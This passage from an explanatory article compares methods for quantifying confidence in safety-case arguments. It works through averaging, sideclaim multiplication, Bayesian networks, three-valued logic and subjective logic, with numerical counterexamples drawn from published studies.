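Multiplying the doubts can count the same prior confidence twice. Suppose an assessor was already 80% confident that the code had no unreachable parts, which is odds of 4 to 1. Testing alone raises this to 95%, or 19 to 1, so it multiplies the odds by 4.75. Static analysis alone raises it to 90%, or 9 to 1, so it multiplies the odds by 2.25. If the two results are independent once we know whether the claim is true, together they give odds of about 43 to 1, or 97.7% confidence. The remaining doubt is 2.3%, more than four times the 0.5% we get by multiplying the doubts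 of 5% and 10%.

### What an average measures

Tomorrow the trains will either run normally or be disrupted, so the two cases form a true partition. The probability that the commuter will be on time is therefore the weighted average of her chances in the two cases, which is 89.5%.

Safety claims often need more than this. A claim that a system copes with every hazard is true only if all its subclaims are true. In the example with three groups of hazards, the assessor has only 80% confidence in the third subclaim, so confidence that all three hold can't be higher than that. If the subclaims are independent, it is 68.4%. The average of 90.5% is higher than either figure because it is roughly the probability that the system copes with a hazard picked at random according to its share of the risk.

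An assessor could also read the average as the share of doubt removed. The rectangle contains only the cases where the claim is false, so covering 90.5% of it removes 90.5% of the original doubt. An assessor who began with 20% doubt would have 1.9% left and be 98.1% confident. This calculation is sensible, but it requires each subclaim's figure to be the share of doubt it removes, which is not how Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence.

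Bloomfield and Rushby also use the average where the subclaims don't form a partition. In their testing argument, they average 99% for the specification, 97% for the test results and 92% for the oracle to get 96% confidence in the software. But the argument needs a correct specification, a clean test and a correct oracle all at once, whereas averaging treats them as alternatives, only one of which will occur. Multiplying the three figures gives 88%. The software may well be correct even with a faulty oracle, so 96% could be about right, but the average is no evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the calculation ignores the dependencies, and they use the example to introduce their network.

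### How the worst case comes back

The step that combines testing and static analysis has a sideclaim that the two are diverse and independent enough. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result of a step by the confidence in its sideclaim. With 90% confidence in this sideclaim, they get 0.995 × 0.9, or 89.5%.

That is more than five points lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the engineers have added a second line of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low, but here it has reduced the calculated confidence.

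The multiplication gives no credit at all for the 10% of cases in which the sideclaim is false. In other words, it treats the claim as false whenever the legs aren't independent, which is the pessimistic assumption again. But a lack of independence doesn't undo the tests. If testing still gives 95% confidence in those cases, the law of total probability gives:

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905

Confidence is then about 99%. The figure depends on what the assessor believes about testing when the independence sideclaim fails.

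| Confidence in the claim if the sideclaim is false | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89.5% |
| 50% | 94.5% |
| 95% | 99.0% |

The middle row could be right if the engineers would discover that the analyses weren't independent by finding that the same misunderstanding had spoiled both. But if the assessor's overall confidence of 95% from testing already accounts for that possibility, the result can't be below 95%. The method's own rule for contained subclaims gives this limit, so 89.5% is too low.

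The 89.5% figure is still valid as a lower limit, but it misleads an assessor who uses it to compare two arguments, because the one with less evidence gets the higher figure. The loss also builds up over several levels. Ten steps, each with a sideclaim at 99%, lower the calculated confidence by almost 10%, whichever rules the assessor uses for the subclaims.

### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

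Researchers have been proposing ways to calculate confidence in safety arguments since the 1990s. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five use Bayesian networks, and one uses weighted averages. The other six use systems that keep disbelief separate from uncertainty, such as Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an assessor assign some belief to "true" and some to "false", and leave the rest unassigned.

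Only two of the twelve proposals came with any empirical assessment. In many of the papers, the evidence was a single example with a plausible result, which proves very little. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, then changed the inputs and looked for results that made no sense, because one such result is enough to show that a method can't be trusted everywhere.

Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. The other three did not necessarily pass, since for two of them the paper did not reproduce an example to work from.

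One counterexample uses a method that turns a safety argument into a Bayesian network. The claim is that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list, which assumes the list is complete.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe, original method | The same, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
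| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% | 0.009% |

In the original method, an assessor who is practically certain that hazards are missing still has 86% confidence in the system. Graydon and Holloway call this implausible. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this case, the last row of the table, would fail their check for logical soundness, because nobody could accept a sideclaim as true with only 0.01% confidence in it. They consider their own figures appropriate for the other rows.

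Both methods fill in the same missing number, the probability that the system is safe if the hazard list is incomplete. Both sets of results fit a 90% probability of safety if the list is complete. If it is incomplete, the original results fit 86.4%, which makes the list's completeness almost irrelevant. Bloomfield and Rushby's results fit zero, which means that any missing hazard, even a trivial one, makes the system unsafe. A realistic figure probably lies between these two, but neither method gives the assessor a way to find it.

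A second group of counterexamples concerns averages. Suppose an argument has two subclaims, with confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If someone splits the stronger subclaim into ten pieces, each with 95% confidence, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that real partitions follow natural divisions, so the choice of how to split a claim is seldom arbitrary.

Averages can also hide one weak subclaim among many strong ones. The check for logical soundness removes extreme cases, such as a subclaim with 1% confidence, but an assessor might accept a subclaim at 70% as true. If 19 others are at 99%, the average is 97.6%, although the chance that all twenty are true is at most 70%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the individual figures will draw attention to such a subclaim, but that requires somebody to look at them and not just at the average.

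### Going back to the worst case on purpose

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, respond to the twelve-method study with a method that calculates a lower limit on confidence. They trace some of the strange results from Bayesian networks to the requirement that the assessor estimate how likely a conclusion is when a premise is false. They consider that probability difficult at best, and typically impossible, to estimate reliably. Their method avoids the need for an estimate by assuming the worst case. They report that it gives the expected answers on the modified examples that caused problems for earlier methods.

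They also argue, less convincingly, that the probability of a conclusion being true when a premise is false isn't worth estimating. If this can happen, they say, the argument contains more premises than it needs, which is a known error of reasoning. But a premise can support a conclusion without being necessary for it to be true. In Barrett and colleagues' example, the developer can miss the one-day limit for detecting an attack and still meet the seven-day limit overall, yet removing the premise about detection would leave no argument.

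*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015), one of the twelve proposals, gives each premise a weight equal to the fraction of confidence that the claim loses if the premise has no support. When an argument needs two premises together and both have a weight of 1, losing support for either one reduces confidence to zero, as in the worst case. With weights of 0.8 and 0.5, some confidence remains if one premise has no support.

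As a side effect, their formula limits confidence in the claim to the average of the weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.5, an assessor who is certain of both premises gets only 65% confidence in the claim. Losing the first premise lowers this to 13%, and losing the second lowers it to 32.5%. Guiochet and colleagues justify the limit by saying that weights below 1 show a lack of trust in the inference. But a premise might have a low weight because the claim could still hold without it, and that is no reason to doubt an argument whose premises are all true.

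### Judging doubts without a number

All these methods require probabilities that assessors often have to guess, which many practitioners would rather not do. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a 2025 study by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, which reports scepticism that a nuanced assessment can be "reduced to a number" and doubts that quantitative methods give trustworthy results. A regulator gains little from a figure that its own reviewers don't believe, even though their doubts don't show that the methods are wrong.

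Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, offer a way to do without one. An assessor marks each claim at the bottom of the argument as true, false or uncertain. To mark it true or false, the assessor needs strong knowledge, which has four conditions:

- The evidence points clearly in one direction, and people have actively looked for evidence against it.
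- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- It comes from a trusted source without a conflict of interest, or an independent party has verified it.
- The people who produced it followed recognised methods correctly.

An assessor can also treat a claim as an assumption if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond.

Under the rule for combining claims, the main claim takes the value its subclaims give it if the sideclaim is true. If the sideclaim is false or uncertain, the main claim becomes uncertain, much like an unsupported claim in Assurance 2.0. The conservative bound instead treats the main claim as false when the sideclaim is false.

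Hafver and colleagues apply this to a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The claim is that the tool performs as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. Tests give strong knowledge that it matches experts who look at the same photographs, but nobody has ruled out that experts might find more cracks up close. The claim is therefore uncertain, and the engineers know which question to investigate next.

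They mention that someone could turn their rule into a probability by giving an uncertain claim a 50% chance of being true:

P(claim) = P(subclaims) × P(sideclaim) + 0.5 × (1 − P(sideclaim))

For testing and static analysis, this gives the 94.5% in the middle row of the earlier table. Hafver and colleagues warn against using the formula, because the numbers would look more precise than the knowledge supports.

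Rating each claim as true, false or uncertain is easier to defend than guessing a percentage, but it discards useful information. A 2% doubt and a 40% doubt can both make a claim uncertain, even though only the smaller may be acceptable. The method can also ignore small doubts that add up. If an argument needs twenty subclaims and the assessor has a 1% doubt about each, all twenty and the conclusion may count as true, although the total doubt could be as high as 20%. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested their method on a real safety case.

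### A place for the missing number

In May 2026, Herd, Kelly and colleagues proposed a way to calculate a result while keeping "uncertain" distinct from "false" (*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*). They use subjective logic, in which an opinion about a claim consists of values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. Eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.8, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.2. More observations reduce the uncertainty.

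Each opinion also has a base rate, the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. To turn an opinion into a single probability, the assessor multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the belief. With a base rate of 0.5, the eight observations give 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Every link between a premise and a conclusion then needs two opinions about the conclusion, one for when the premise is true and one for when it is false. The second is another form of the missing number, which the assessor now has to state openly.

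In their worked example, however, Herd and colleagues set all these second opinions to full disbelief, which they explain is a conservative choice that treats each premise as necessary. When data are scarce, they recommend starting with a cautious opinion that has high disbelief and recording the choice in writing. So they still assume the worst case, but a reviewer can see the assumption and change it.

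Suppose an assessor has a 5% doubt about a premise and is certain of the conclusion if the premise is true. If the assessor treats the conclusion as false whenever the premise is false (full disbelief), confidence in the conclusion is 95%. If the assessor instead falls back on a base rate for the conclusion (full uncertainty), confidence is 97.5% with a base rate of 0.5, or 99.5% if similar projects suggest 0.9. Full uncertainty describes a broken argument better, but the assessor then has to find evidence for the base rate.

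The example also shows how confidence falls from link to link. Herd and colleagues give each link a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 for the case where its premise is true. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, the main claim has a belief of only 0.86. With more realistic evidence, it has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21.

Some of their rules for combining opinions require independent evidence. They acknowledge that real safety cases often break this condition, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset. Larger arguments also require more opinions, since every link needs two.
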